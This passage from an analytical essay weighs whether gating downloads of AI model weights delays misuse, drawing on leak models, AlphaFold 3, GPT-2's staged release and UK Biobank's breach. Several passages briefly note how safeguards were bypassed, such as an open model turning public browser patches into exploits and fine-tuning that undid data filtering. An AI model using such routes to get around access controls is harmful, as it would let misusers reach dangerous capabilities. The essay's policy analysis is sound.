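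At those baseline rates, a two-week window like Z.ai's would succeed about 9% of the time. Two weeks may be enough to test a model and strengthen its safeguards, which was Z.ai's stated purpose, but it is very little time to repair other people's software. OpenAI released the largest version of its language model GPT-2 264 days after announcing it, and a window of that length would succeed about 66% of the time.

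Getting a fix to users often takes longer than writing it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users hadn't yet received them. A defender who publishes a fix before shipping it may therefore give attackers the information they need, and users could be worse off if the defenders' head start ends before the fix ships. Commey suggests ending the head start when milestones are met, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of on a fixed date.

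Ordinary gates screen applicants for a university address or a non-commercial purpose, and seldom for whether they will do defensive work. Many of the people admitted will do no such work, and some who would do it can't get in.

### What a public leak does to the delay

In Commey's model, adversaries and defenders find their substitutes independently of each other. He says this rules out common shocks, which are events that give many actors access at once. The head-start formula also leaves out leaks by the selected defenders. A public leak, like the one that made LLaMA public within about a week, is a common shock and may well come from an approved recipient.

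One extra term brings leaks into the model. If public leaks occur at a rate of ν per year, an actor is still without the capability at time *t* only if they have found no substitute and nobody has leaked the weights. The amount that withholding denies them becomes

*q* · e^(−(λᵢ + ν)*t*).

Allowing for a possible leak multiplies every group's figure by the same factor, e^(−ν*t). The opportunists' figure falls the most in absolute terms because it depended most on their having no other route. In the head-start formula, ν is added to λ_S, because a leak ends the race just as an adversary's success does.

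The leak rate grows with the number of recipients. The table uses Commey's baseline rates and assumes that each recipient independently leaks at a rate of 0.1% a year. The 0.1% figure is illustrative, not measured.

| | No leaks | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still denied to sophisticated adversaries after a year | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.14 | under 0.001 |
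| Still denied to defenders outside the gate after a year | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.18 | under 0.001 |
| Still denied to opportunists after a year | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.37 | under 0.001 |
| Chance of a head start with a one-year window | 70% | 68% | 56% | 19% |

The possibility of a leak changes little with 100 recipients, but with 10,000 the gate keeps almost nobody from getting the weights after a year. Defenders who work fast still have some chance of finishing before the leak. A developer who wants to protect many systems has a reason to admit many defenders, but each one makes an early leak more likely. Commey's model includes the benefit of wider coverage but not this added risk, so it probably overstates how good large defenders' windows are.

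The table overstates the damage from a leak because it treats the copy as useful to everyone at once. With LLaMA, less skilled people had to wait for others to fix its settings. Commey examines a similar lag for deliberate releases. When he let defenders and sophisticated adversaries take different times to put released weights to use, immediate release with safeguards beat the defenders' window only if defenders were quicker. So a leak that skilled attackers can exploit before anyone else is worse for defenders than the bare formula suggests, but better for a developer worried mainly about opportunists.

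Like a leak, a rival's release of an equally good model as an open download is a common shock, because every actor gets a substitute on the same day. Commey counts rival releases among the routes that make up each actor's separate rate, but they are bound to reach adversaries and defenders together. This happened with AlphaFold 3, where a substitute arrived before gated downloads began.

### AlphaFold 3 and its reproductions

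Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company also owned by Alphabet, published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. Earlier versions predicted the shapes of proteins, and this one also predicted how they bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, which is valuable for designing drugs. At first outsiders could use it only through a website. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reported that the site allowed ten requests a day, later twenty, and offered a fixed list of small molecules, so nobody could test a new drug candidate on it. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, and DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months.

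The restrictions seem to have been motivated more by commercial interests than by fear of misuse. John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, reportedly said that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the added biosecurity risk. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, told *Nature* that DeepMind had to balance access for scientists against Alphabet's plans to pursue drug discovery through Isomorphic. The gate's main purpose was therefore to delay drug companies. This makes it a good test of how long a gate can delay capable outsiders with a strong motive, though not of how gates work on criminals.

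Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and gated weights on 11 November 2024 (The Decoder, *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*, 2024). Applicants must work for or on behalf of a non-commercial organisation: a university, a non-profit or research institute, or an educational, journalism or government body. Recipients may not share the weights outside their organisation, use them in research for companies, or train similar models on the output. On the application form, Google DeepMind asks for a web page that proves the organisation exists, but accepts a LinkedIn page if the organisation has no site of its own.

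The second page of the form asks whether the applicant will give other researchers in the organisation access, for example on a shared computing cluster. Boston University tells its researchers to answer no and to expect a reply within a few hours to a few days. Successful applicants get an email with a link to the files on Google Drive. The gate therefore delays an academic by up to a few days, whereas a drug company cannot get access at all.

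Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, before DeepMind started taking requests for the AlphaFold 3 weights. Boltz-1, from a laboratory at MIT, followed in November, the same month as the gated weights. ByteDance, the Chinese technology company behind a model called Protenix, also published a reproduction within months, according to Understanding AI. All three groups worked from the training details in the AlphaFold 3 paper and didn't need the weights.

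Ouyang reports in *Democratizing science with Boltz-1* that doctoral students and a researcher built the MIT model in four months. They borrowed computing power from the US Department of Energy and a drug company, because the project was bigger than anything the laboratory had attempted. Ouyang wrote for the MIT clinic that produced the model, so the claim that it reached "AlphaFold3-level accuracy" is MIT's own.

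Other evidence suggests the reproductions were useful but uneven. Understanding AI describes the early ones as partial. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia professor who leads a reproduction called OpenFold, says that improving accuracy on one type of molecule often reduces it on another, so a model can match AlphaFold 3 in some areas but not others. His group released a preview only in October 2025, and the project had used about $17 million of donated computing by the end of that year. Scientists who wanted an open model in the meantime praised Boltz-2, which came out in June 2025. The wait for an adequate substitute therefore ranged from about four months after the paper to a year or more, depending on which molecules a company cared about.

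Hugging Face's *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* offers seven reproductions of AlphaFold 3 that run from the same code, all under permissive licences. On one small artificial protein, their errors ranged from 0.52 to 1.75 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 0.61 for AlphaFold 3. That protein was an easy one, so the result is weak evidence of their accuracy on others. The package leaves out AlphaFold 3's own weights and directs users to request them from Google, so at least some volunteers who could easily handle the file have respected the gate.

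If no recipient has let a copy leave an approved laboratory, the gate has delayed access to the file for nearly two years so far, and for companies it may do so indefinitely. It has delayed access to the capability far less, because companies could already use Chai-1 to predict how a drug binds to a protein two months before the gate existed. Most of the delay outsiders faced came from the time it takes to retrain such a model and from the six months in which DeepMind offered its own model only through a website.

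The restrictions may even have shortened the wait for open versions. Understanding AI reports that they created immediate demand for such versions, and drug companies helped pay for OpenFold because they didn't want to depend on Google. AlQuraishi's group had begun its reproduction by June 2024, a month after the paper. In Commey's model, actors work harder to find a substitute when access is worth more to them, but that effort affects only their own rate of finding one. Here, a few well-funded groups produced models that anyone can download, including people who could never have trained one.

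AlphaFold 3 was probably easier to reproduce than most gated models. Its developers had published a detailed description of the method, much of the training data was public, and a large industry wanted the result. If a developer kept the method secret and few people wanted the model, the same access form might delay reproduction for years.

### How soon open models catch up

Several groups measure how long open, downloadable general language models take to match the best hosted models. Epoch AI put the average lag from January to late May 2026 at four months. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, it took the best open model available on each day and looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that model.

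The estimated lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch counted an open model as level with the older leader if it beat that leader in at least 5% of statistical resamples of the scores. If the open model's estimated score must be strictly higher, the lag rises to six months. An earlier estimate of the average lag, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Even six months may understate the gap. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones, and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside providers that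 may serve open models badly.

In July 2026, AISI found that open models trailed hosted ones by four to seven months in hacking, the area where a head start matters most at present. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched hosted models released in February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these as Claude Opus 4.5, a hosted model released in November 2025. AISI considers the networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they lack the active defenders a real intruder might meet.

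AISI also warned that its result didn't predict how soon open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Later tests suggest the warning was sensible. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at turning browser flaws into attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has grown since July, but both put it at well under a year.

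### Why nobody waits exactly that long

These lags are times between two releases. Commey's formula uses the time an actor takes to get an adequate substitute, which he points out is a different quantity and says nobody has measured. If the two were the same, a four-month average wait would mean a rate of 3 a year, and release would add only e^(−3), or about 0.05, to what an actor can do after one year. That is roughly an eighth of the 0.39 that his own rate gives for sophisticated adversaries.

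The lags measure how far open models trail the best hosted model, but gated models are rarely that capable. If a gated model is already half a year behind the leaders when it comes out, an open model of equal general ability is probably already available, and the gate doesn't delay anyone who knows about the open one. A gate on a frontier model would delay people by several months. A gated model for a specialised science may have no open equivalent, and the average lag for language models can't be used to predict when one will appear.

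The actor's goal matters as much. Benchmarks average over many tasks, but a fraudster needs a model good enough at fraud, and may have found one years ago. An attacker who needs the hardest kind of exploit may still lack a suitable model long after open models have caught up on average. Some actors wait less time than any release lag, because they can lie on the form or use an ungated copy.

The delay is longer for others, because not everyone who can download a model has the hardware to run it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it, but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors. A hobbyist with a single graphics card has to wait for a smaller model that performs as well, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that this wait was up to a year.

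## The view that a gate filters out some misusers

A casual user who gives up at a gate never gets the model. If casual users would have done much of the harm, a gate is worth having even if it stops nobody else.

### The case for stopping casual misusers

Even if a gate stops only casual users, as critics complain, it is still useful against the kinds of misuse in which casual users do significant harm. For example, a man who wants a fake nude picture of a former colleague may want it only for one evening. If he has to give his legal name and date of birth and then wait two days for the model, he may well drop the idea, which spares the colleague even though a more persistent man could have got through.

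The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes a similar judgement about a different safeguard, the content filters and monitoring tools that developers sometimes ship with a model's weights. Anyone who runs the model can easily switch these tools off, but the institute's researchers still think they can help prevent accidents and harmful use by unsophisticated actors.

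That judgement only partly applies to gates. Filters and gates both rely on people not bothering to get round them. But a filter can stay with a copy until someone removes it, so it may still affect a person who got the model from a friend, while a gate affects only people who go to the official source. Switching off a filter also takes some technical knowledge, unlike filling in a form. A filter therefore probably stops more unsophisticated people than a form.

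The institute says its ratings of these techniques are best guesses, and it doesn't estimate how many people each one stops. It lists identity checks separately, as a way to grant access selectively.

### Login walls on model marketplaces

In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) studied how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai (a site for image-generating models) handle models that people can misuse. The sites prefer not to remove a model that has any good use. Instead, they often make it harder to get, for example by requiring an account.

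In 2018, GitHub seems to have let only logged-in users download the code for faceswap, a popular tool for making deepfakes. It apparently lifted the restriction in 2019. Comparing the number of downloads, or better still of abusive videos, before, during and after the restriction would have come close to a natural experiment, but Gorwa and Veale report neither count. Civitai later began requiring an account to view potentially explicit images and models.

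Gorwa and Veale think Hugging Face's gates may help shift liability onto identifiable users. But because the site doesn't verify users' contact details, they suggest one could see the arrangement as "friction theatre". They doubt that login walls work unless a site limits how many accounts one person can open or ties accounts to real identities. They consider both measures difficult and potentially problematic.

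They are a little more hopeful about a smaller measure, switching off the box on a model's page where visitors can try the model. This may limit harm from opportunism and single queries. It does little to prevent large-scale harm, because anyone who downloads the model can run it elsewhere.

In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from 4chan, to Hugging Face. His bot had already posted more than 30,000 messages on 4chan. Hugging Face's chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with more disclaimers and without the try-out box or one-click deployment. The staff then decided to block it completely. One employee explained that they couldn't find a gate or licence that would ensure people used it only for research.

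All 30,000 messages came from the model's own maker, and no gate on his model could have stopped him. A gate could have kept out curious visitors who wanted to try a few prompts, but they would probably have done much less harm.

Neither Gorwa and Veale nor the UK AI Security Institute measured how many misusers any kind of friction turns away, so the rates in the example below are assumptions chosen to show how the argument works.

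### Counting heads and counting harm

Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if it were an open download, 800 of them casual misusers and 200 determined ones. If a gate stops 70% of the casual misusers (560 people) and 5% of the determined ones (10 people), it stops 570 people, or 57% of the total.

Suppose each casual misuser does one unit of harm and each determined misuser does 50. Without the gate, the whole group would do 800 + 200 × 50 = 10,800 units. The gate averts 560 + 10 × 50 = 1,060 units, or 9.8%. It stops most misusers, but over 90% of the harm still happens, so its supporters and opponents can both cite accurate figures.

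Both figures apply only if nobody the gate stops finds a substitute. If half of the people it stops find one, the gate screens out 28.5% of the misusers and prevents 4.9% of the harm.

The formula behind these results is short. Let *w* be the share of all the harm that casual misusers would do without a gate, *a* the fraction of casual misusers the gate stops, *b* the fraction of determined ones it stops, and *d* the fraction of stopped people who find a substitute. The share of harm averted is

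(1 − *d*) · (*aw* + *b*(1 − *w*)).

The number of casual misusers and the harm each person does affect the result only through *w*. In the example, *w* is 800/10,800, or about 7%, so the result is close to *b*, which is 5%. The table keeps the same two stopping rates, assumes no substitutes, and shows how the share of harm averted changes.

| Harm done by a determined misuser, compared with a casual one | 50% of misusers are casual | 80% are casual | 95% are casual | 99% are casual |
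|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 38% | 57% | 67% | 69% |
| 5 times as much | 16% | 34% | 56% | 67% |
| 50 times as much | 6% | 10% | 23% | 48% |
| 1,000 times as much | 5% | 5% | 6% | 11% |

People who disagree about gates may simply be assuming different values from this table. This gate should avert more than half of the harm if 95% of misusers are casual and determined ones do five times the harm. If a few people could do a thousand times the harm, it should avert about 5%, almost regardless of how many casual misusers there are.

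The ten determined people account for nearly half of the 1,060 units averted. If the gate stopped every casual misuser but still only 5% of the determined ones, it would avert 12% of the harm. If it instead stopped 10% of the determined ones and no more casual ones than before, it would avert 14%. When a few people do most of the harm, making the gate slightly harder for them to pass averts more harm than stopping everyone else.

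Substitutes make this harder, because determined people are the ones who look for them. Suppose a fifth of the casual misusers and four-fifths of the determined misusers whom the gate stops find a substitute. The gate then screens out 45% of the misusers but averts only 5.1% of the harm.

### Sexual images and biological attacks

Gates seem well suited to limiting fake sexual images. Many people make them, often of someone they know, and most abusers probably have few victims. Gorwa and Veale note that Civitai makes it technically easy for an ex or a stalker with enough photos of a person to train a model on them. On these assumptions, the harm falls towards the upper right of the table, where a gate averts more than half of it.

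But a casual abuser may never download any weights, because an app or a website is easier to use. DeepNude, an app released in 2019, altered photographs of women to make them appear naked. Its creator withdrew it after an outcry, but others reverse-engineered the model and put it on GitHub without the original interface. GitHub removed copies, but several copycat projects were still online in late 2023.

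The person who meets a gate on the weights is therefore often the one building the app. If he gets through, everyone who uses his app can avoid the gate, and much of the harm they do depends on his success. If we count that harm as his, a single determined misuser may do thousands of times as much harm as a casual one who runs the model alone. A gate on image weights still filters out impulsive people where nobody offers a convenient app, but communities that share such models make this less common.

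For a biological attack, *w* is close to zero. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that AI gives lone actors mainly information and help with troubleshooting, and that a lack of expertise and the laboratory work still hold them back. Organised groups can do more with the same help because they can pool skills and equipment. States may gain less in relative terms, but a small gain could have greater consequences.

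A gate's effect on risk depends almost entirely on *b*, the fraction of capable and determined people it stops. Turning away thousands of curious people who could never grow a virus hardly changes the risk. If *b* were only 5%, the gate would still be better than an open download of the same model, but that would be far too low to make a dangerous model safe to release.

Novices may become more capable of causing harm. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, however, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Turning novices away now has little benefit, but it will become worthwhile for some of them if AI also begins to make up for missing laboratory skills.

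### Downloads for credentialed researchers

To stop more determined people, a developer has to check something that applicants can't simply type into a form. For example, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that only credentialed researchers be able to download models that exceed agreed safety thresholds but have clear scientific value. The proposal draws on dbGaP, an American archive of genetic and health data, and UK Biobank, a British charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers.

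A few medical models are already gated this way to protect privacy. *EHRSHOT* (2023) describes a model trained on the records of about 2.5 million patients at Stanford Medicine. Researchers must register under their own identity, agree to data use terms and get approval before they can have the weights, because the developers feared that the model might reveal medical data. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) similarly limits the weights to researchers who hold the licences required for the patient data.

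UK Biobank reviews each application, and the applicant's institution signs a contract to keep the data secure, according to UK Biobank's *A message to our participants*. A criminal who could get past a form by lying needs a real institution to sign for him. The institution could also lose its own access, which gives it a reason to supervise its staff.

If such a check stopped 95% of the casual misusers in the example and half of the determined ones, it would prevent 53% of the harm instead of 9.8%. These rates are also guesses, but they show why the proposal is attractive.

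Someone has to check the people who request access. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that choosing the right outside users for a closed system is already a problem of due diligence. *BioFirewall* (2026), a tool for screening biological designs made with AI, implements a recommendation by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, to match access to both the risk and the user's verified legitimacy. The software has a place to add a credential check, but no authority issues credentials for it.

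Zhang's radicalised graduate researcher would still pass the check, because a credential doesn't show what a person intends. The check is most useful against people with no institutional affiliation, whether they already have the skill or could learn it from the model.

### What happened at UK Biobank

In April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank then found two more listings. In *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, the technology minister, Murray (2026), said that at least one of the three datasets appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers, though without names or addresses. Other sellers sold help with getting through the gate by applying for legitimate access.

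Financial Express' *Medical data of half a million British volunteers put up for sale* quotes Murray as telling Parliament that "this was a legitimate download by a legitimately accredited organisation." But an inquiry by UK Biobank (2026) found that in two of the three cases, the people who took the data had never been through the credential check. In one, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project exported the data with the login of a colleague who had passed the check. In the other, a temporary employee got in through the account of a registered researcher who had also passed it.

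A developer could make logins harder to share, for example by requiring a second check at each sign-in. But once an approved researcher has saved the weights on a laboratory computer, colleagues may not need a login. An identifier in the file, like the one in AlphaFold 3's weights, would point to the approved researcher and might not reveal who copied the file.

Some recipients are merely careless. UK Biobank, which has approved more than 20,000 scientists, acknowledges that in a small proportion of cases they unintentionally put participants' data on public websites along with their findings. A researcher could do the same with weights by uploading a whole project folder, and anyone who found it would have a working copy of the model.

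Three listings for 20,000 approved scientists give a rough rate of 0.015% for leaks by vetted people or those around them. If recipients of weights leaked independently at that rate, a gate with 100 recipients would have about a 1.5% chance of at least one leak, and one with 1,000 recipients about 14%. The true rate is probably higher, because the three listings exclude careless postings and any private sharing that nobody reported. The comparison is also loose because medical data and model weights attract different buyers.

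The contracts and records did help after the event. UK Biobank linked the listings to hospitals in China and banned the institutions involved, and Alibaba took the listings down. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, but acknowledges there was limited opportunity to verify its findings independently. *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, by the British campaign group medConfidential, calls the inquiry neither comprehensive nor forensic.

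### Why UK Biobank stopped handing over files

UK Biobank is a weaker precedent for gated downloads than it looks, because it had largely replaced them with hosted access a year before Özcan and colleagues published their proposal. From 2012, approved researchers could download data but had to delete it when their project ended. In mid-2024, UK Biobank made its own online platform the default, and most researchers could then use the data only there.

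The sellers exported their data from this platform. UK Biobank banned researchers from downloading participants' data and had some technical controls, but it let them download their results without checking what the files contained. After the breach, it closed the platform and said it would not reopen it without checking everything researchers export, manually at first and automatically from early 2027. It also set out to confirm that researchers had deleted the data they downloaded years earlier. By mid-November, the platform had been closed for about half a year. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that UK Biobank was waiting for official approval to reopen in stages, with closer checks on researchers and their institutions.

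Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, conclude from the case that oversight has to continue after the access review, while people use the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for hazardous biological data used to train AI. Researchers would work in a controlled environment, and staff could check their results for dangerous sequences or protocols before releasing them.

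A developer can't do this with a gated download, because a check on outgoing files would have to hold back the weights themselves. The developer can require audits and deletion in the contract, but has to rely on the recipient to reveal every copy. Özcan and colleagues also suggest sandboxes, where researchers can work with a model without getting its weights. UK Biobank's experience supports that part of their proposal better than it supports downloads.

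### Tiers for biological models

Several proposals would set access according to how dangerous a model or question is. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides biological questions into three sets. It proposes that a model refuse the most dangerous questions for nearly everyone, answer questions about other sensitive research only for verified researchers, and answer ordinary biology questions for anyone. It includes 542 test questions, 398 of which a model should refuse when an ordinary user asks.

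A host can apply these rules one question at a time. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that a host could also restrict users who often set off its safety monitors. A developer that offers the model for download has to decide once, for the whole model. It could leave the most dangerous material out of the training data and give the rest to verified researchers. But Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers partly undid this kind of filtering in a genetic model, Evo 2, by fine-tuning it on the missing type of data.

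Chan and colleagues call access control the most consequential safeguard for biological models, because no one can monitor use or revoke access once weights are openly released. They place downloads for vetted researchers between open release and hosted access. But a gated download is no easier to monitor or revoke than an open one.

Substitutes are also common. An analysis that Chan and colleagues cite examined 57 leading biological AI tools and found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

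*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) uses gated weights only in its middle tier, for research and experimentation. For the most capable systems, it gives vetted organisations some access but allows no public downloads. That seems sensible, because a 14% chance of a leak may be tolerable for a model whose misuse would do limited harm, but not for one that could help somebody start an epidemic.

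## The view that a gate signals norms and gives the law something to act on

Even a gate that approves nearly everyone might reduce misuse indirectly. Other developers may see it and take more care with their own models, and people who download the weights may hesitate to pass them on. The gate also gives the developer a list of users and the promises they made, which it can use in court. A criminal who wants the model is unlikely to care about any of this, but most criminals depend on someone else to leak the weights or publish a substitute, and that person may have a reputation or assets to lose.

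### GPT-2 and the developers who followed

GPT-2 is the best historical test of the claim about norms, meaning shared expectations of how people should behave. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, fearing that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, while four research institutions studied GPT-2 under agreements with the company.

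GPT-2 had no download form for the public, so the case is a test of whether a famous laboratory's restraint changes what other developers do. An ordinary download form attracts far less attention and probably has less influence.

Several developers limited their releases. Hugging Face kept its own large GPT-2 model private. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the larger versions of GROVER, a model that writes and detects fake news. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a version about as big as those already public. In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model.

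That is fairly good evidence of restraint, but the restraint may not all have come from a norm. OpenAI found these conversations difficult partly because they involved proprietary systems, and a company may keep a model private simply because it is valuable. Salesforce tried a review process based on early work by the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body, and then published its large model, CTRL, with an analysis of the effects on society. The norm seems to have affected how Salesforce released the model, but not whether it did.

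### A student who held back and a pair who published

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 on computers that Google lent him. He announced that he would publish it on 1 July 2019 and invited people to change his mind. He was unconvinced after an hour's conversation with OpenAI staff, but a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, later persuaded him not to publish. Leahy still held most of his views about GPT-2, but he now thought researchers should get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before someone builds a truly dangerous model.

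His copy was also poor. In an *Addendum* to his posts, he gave its results on three standard tests where lower scores are better. GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while his model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had already released. He did think that he could easily fix its faults, and that someone else could save computing time by starting from the model he had decided to withhold.

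Leahy's case is still the clearest example of a norm influencing a determined hobbyist. He had the skill to replicate the model and had publicly committed to releasing it. But he was using his own name, he wanted to do the right thing, and people spent hours arguing with him, none of which a download form provides.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, replicated GPT-2 that August and released the weights. Their model scored similarly to GPT-2 on most tests. They estimated that the replication cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argue that OpenAI's strategy of withholding the weights relied on the model being hard to replicate, yet two students with no experience of language modelling had done it. Since many others could do the same, they thought withholding the weights achieved little,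 while releasing them would help people build tools to detect machine-written text.

The students adapted GROVER's code, so its developers had helped them without releasing the largest weights. The students said they had tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions and failed. Unlike Leahy, they apparently never got a meeting with OpenAI, but they also disagreed with the company on the substance, so a meeting might have changed nothing.

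Anyone could now download a comparable model, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and three months before it released the full version. A norm against publishing is fragile in the same way as a gate. Adding the Brown pair to OpenAI's count gives at least seven teams able to replicate the model. If each independently had a 90% chance of keeping its copy private, there would be only a 48% chance that all seven did.

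### What would-be misusers made of it

Solaiman and colleagues divided malicious actors into three tiers: people with little skill or money, people who could program well enough to build a spam tool, and well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones. They expected the staged release to affect mainly the lower and middle tiers. OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse, and the people it found discussing misuse showed little technical understanding and shared no clearly malicious code.

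OpenAI attributed this discussion to press coverage of its February announcement, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. If OpenAI is right, potential misusers learned that the model was worth having from the same publicity that spread the norm to other laboratories. The publicity did little visible damage in 2019, when using the model took some skill. A warning about a model that anyone can run at home might do more.

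OpenAI acknowledged that the forum evidence was of little use for judging the top tier, because such groups are hard to observe. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it accepted that motivated actors could replicate language models without a release. Other developers had already published larger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule largely to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

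### Open licences in 2026

Later developers mostly did not adopt gates. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, a survey of machine-learning researchers, suggests that researchers might have accepted them. Support for requiring researchers to share their work fell when the question was about code, training data and trained models. But people who oppose compulsory sharing don't necessarily want to vet those who download a model.

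By 2026 many of the strongest downloadable models had permissive licences. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model for almost any purpose. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, American government evaluators called GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads and were the base for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. Gated models made up only a few per cent of downloads in 2025.

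Caution before release has lasted better than checks on recipients. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 resembles OpenAI's approach in 2019, although there is no evidence that Z.ai was copying it. Governments also prompt some of this caution. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes an American developer that first gave its new models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request.

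Competition probably explains much of the difference. A developer can test a model for two weeks and still publish it before its rivals catch up. But a developer that uses a gate loses users for as long as the model is available, and those users can go to a rival that doesn't use one.

### Why a porous gate is a weak signal

A gate is evidence of care only if careful developers are more likely to use one than careless ones. A click-through form takes minutes to set up, so a developer that has never tested its model for dangerous abilities can add one. People who know that anyone can get past the form may reasonably conclude that the developer wanted to look responsible.

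An expensive gate is stronger evidence than a cheap one that its developer is careful. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all developers are careful, and that 60% of the careful ones and 50% of the careless ones use click-through gates. Seeing a click-through gate raises the probability that its developer is careful from 50% to about 55%. If instead 40% of careful developers and only 5% of careless ones pay staff to check every applicant, seeing those checks raises the probability to 89%. Even a restriction that burdens the developer can fail to convince people, though. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for nine months, and many commentators called it a publicity stunt.

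What other developers learn from a gate also depends on why it was built. Google gates AlphaFold 3 largely to keep drug companies out, so a developer who copies the gate learns how to protect a business rather than how to prevent misuse. If nobody enforces a gate's terms, recipients may even come to see breaking them as normal.

The objection is weaker for honest recipients, because filling in a form can remind them what the developer expects, even if it doesn't prove that the developer was careful. The volunteers who left AlphaFold 3's weights out of their package may have wanted to respect Google's wishes or to avoid legal trouble, and these motives are hard to separate.

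### Promises, records and notice

OpenAI's agreement with the institutions that studied GPT-2 shows how much a developer can write into a contract. Each partner institution could use the model only for the research purposes listed in its copy of the agreement. It could not give the model to anyone else, use it commercially, or publish modified versions without permission. It had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and send any paper for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

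Negotiating these terms took a lot of work, even for four partners. Solaiman and colleagues suggest that a shared system could vet participants once and give them access to several models. A mass gate avoids the negotiation by giving everyone the same terms, but when 100,000 people have access, nobody reads monthly reports from them.

A gate can give a developer a contract, which lets it claim compensation from a recipient who breaks a promise or ask a court to order the recipient to stop. It can also create a record of who received the file, which gives investigators a starting point. Notice of forbidden uses makes it hard for a company to claim it didn't know the weights were for research only. The terms can also help the developer show a hosting site that a copy is unauthorised and should come down.

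Much of the effect comes before anyone goes to court. A company's lawyers may read the licence and tell its engineers to choose another model. A university may tell its staff to request their own copies, as Boston University does for AlphaFold 3. These organisations stay away or comply because of terms that a fraudster would never read, but few of them were planning the harms that people fear most.

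### Who has something to lose

The threat of a lawsuit matters only if the developer can identify the person who broke the terms, a court can reach them, and they have something to lose. The expected loss from breaking the terms is roughly the chance of being identified, times the chance that a court can reach the person, times the loss they would then suffer. The figures below are illustrative.

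| Recipient | Chance of identification | Chance a court can reach them | Loss if it does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | 50% | 90% | $1 million | $450,000 |
| Hobbyist using a real name | 50% | 90% | $10,000 | $4,500 |
| Anonymous account abroad | 5% | 5% | $10,000 | $25 |

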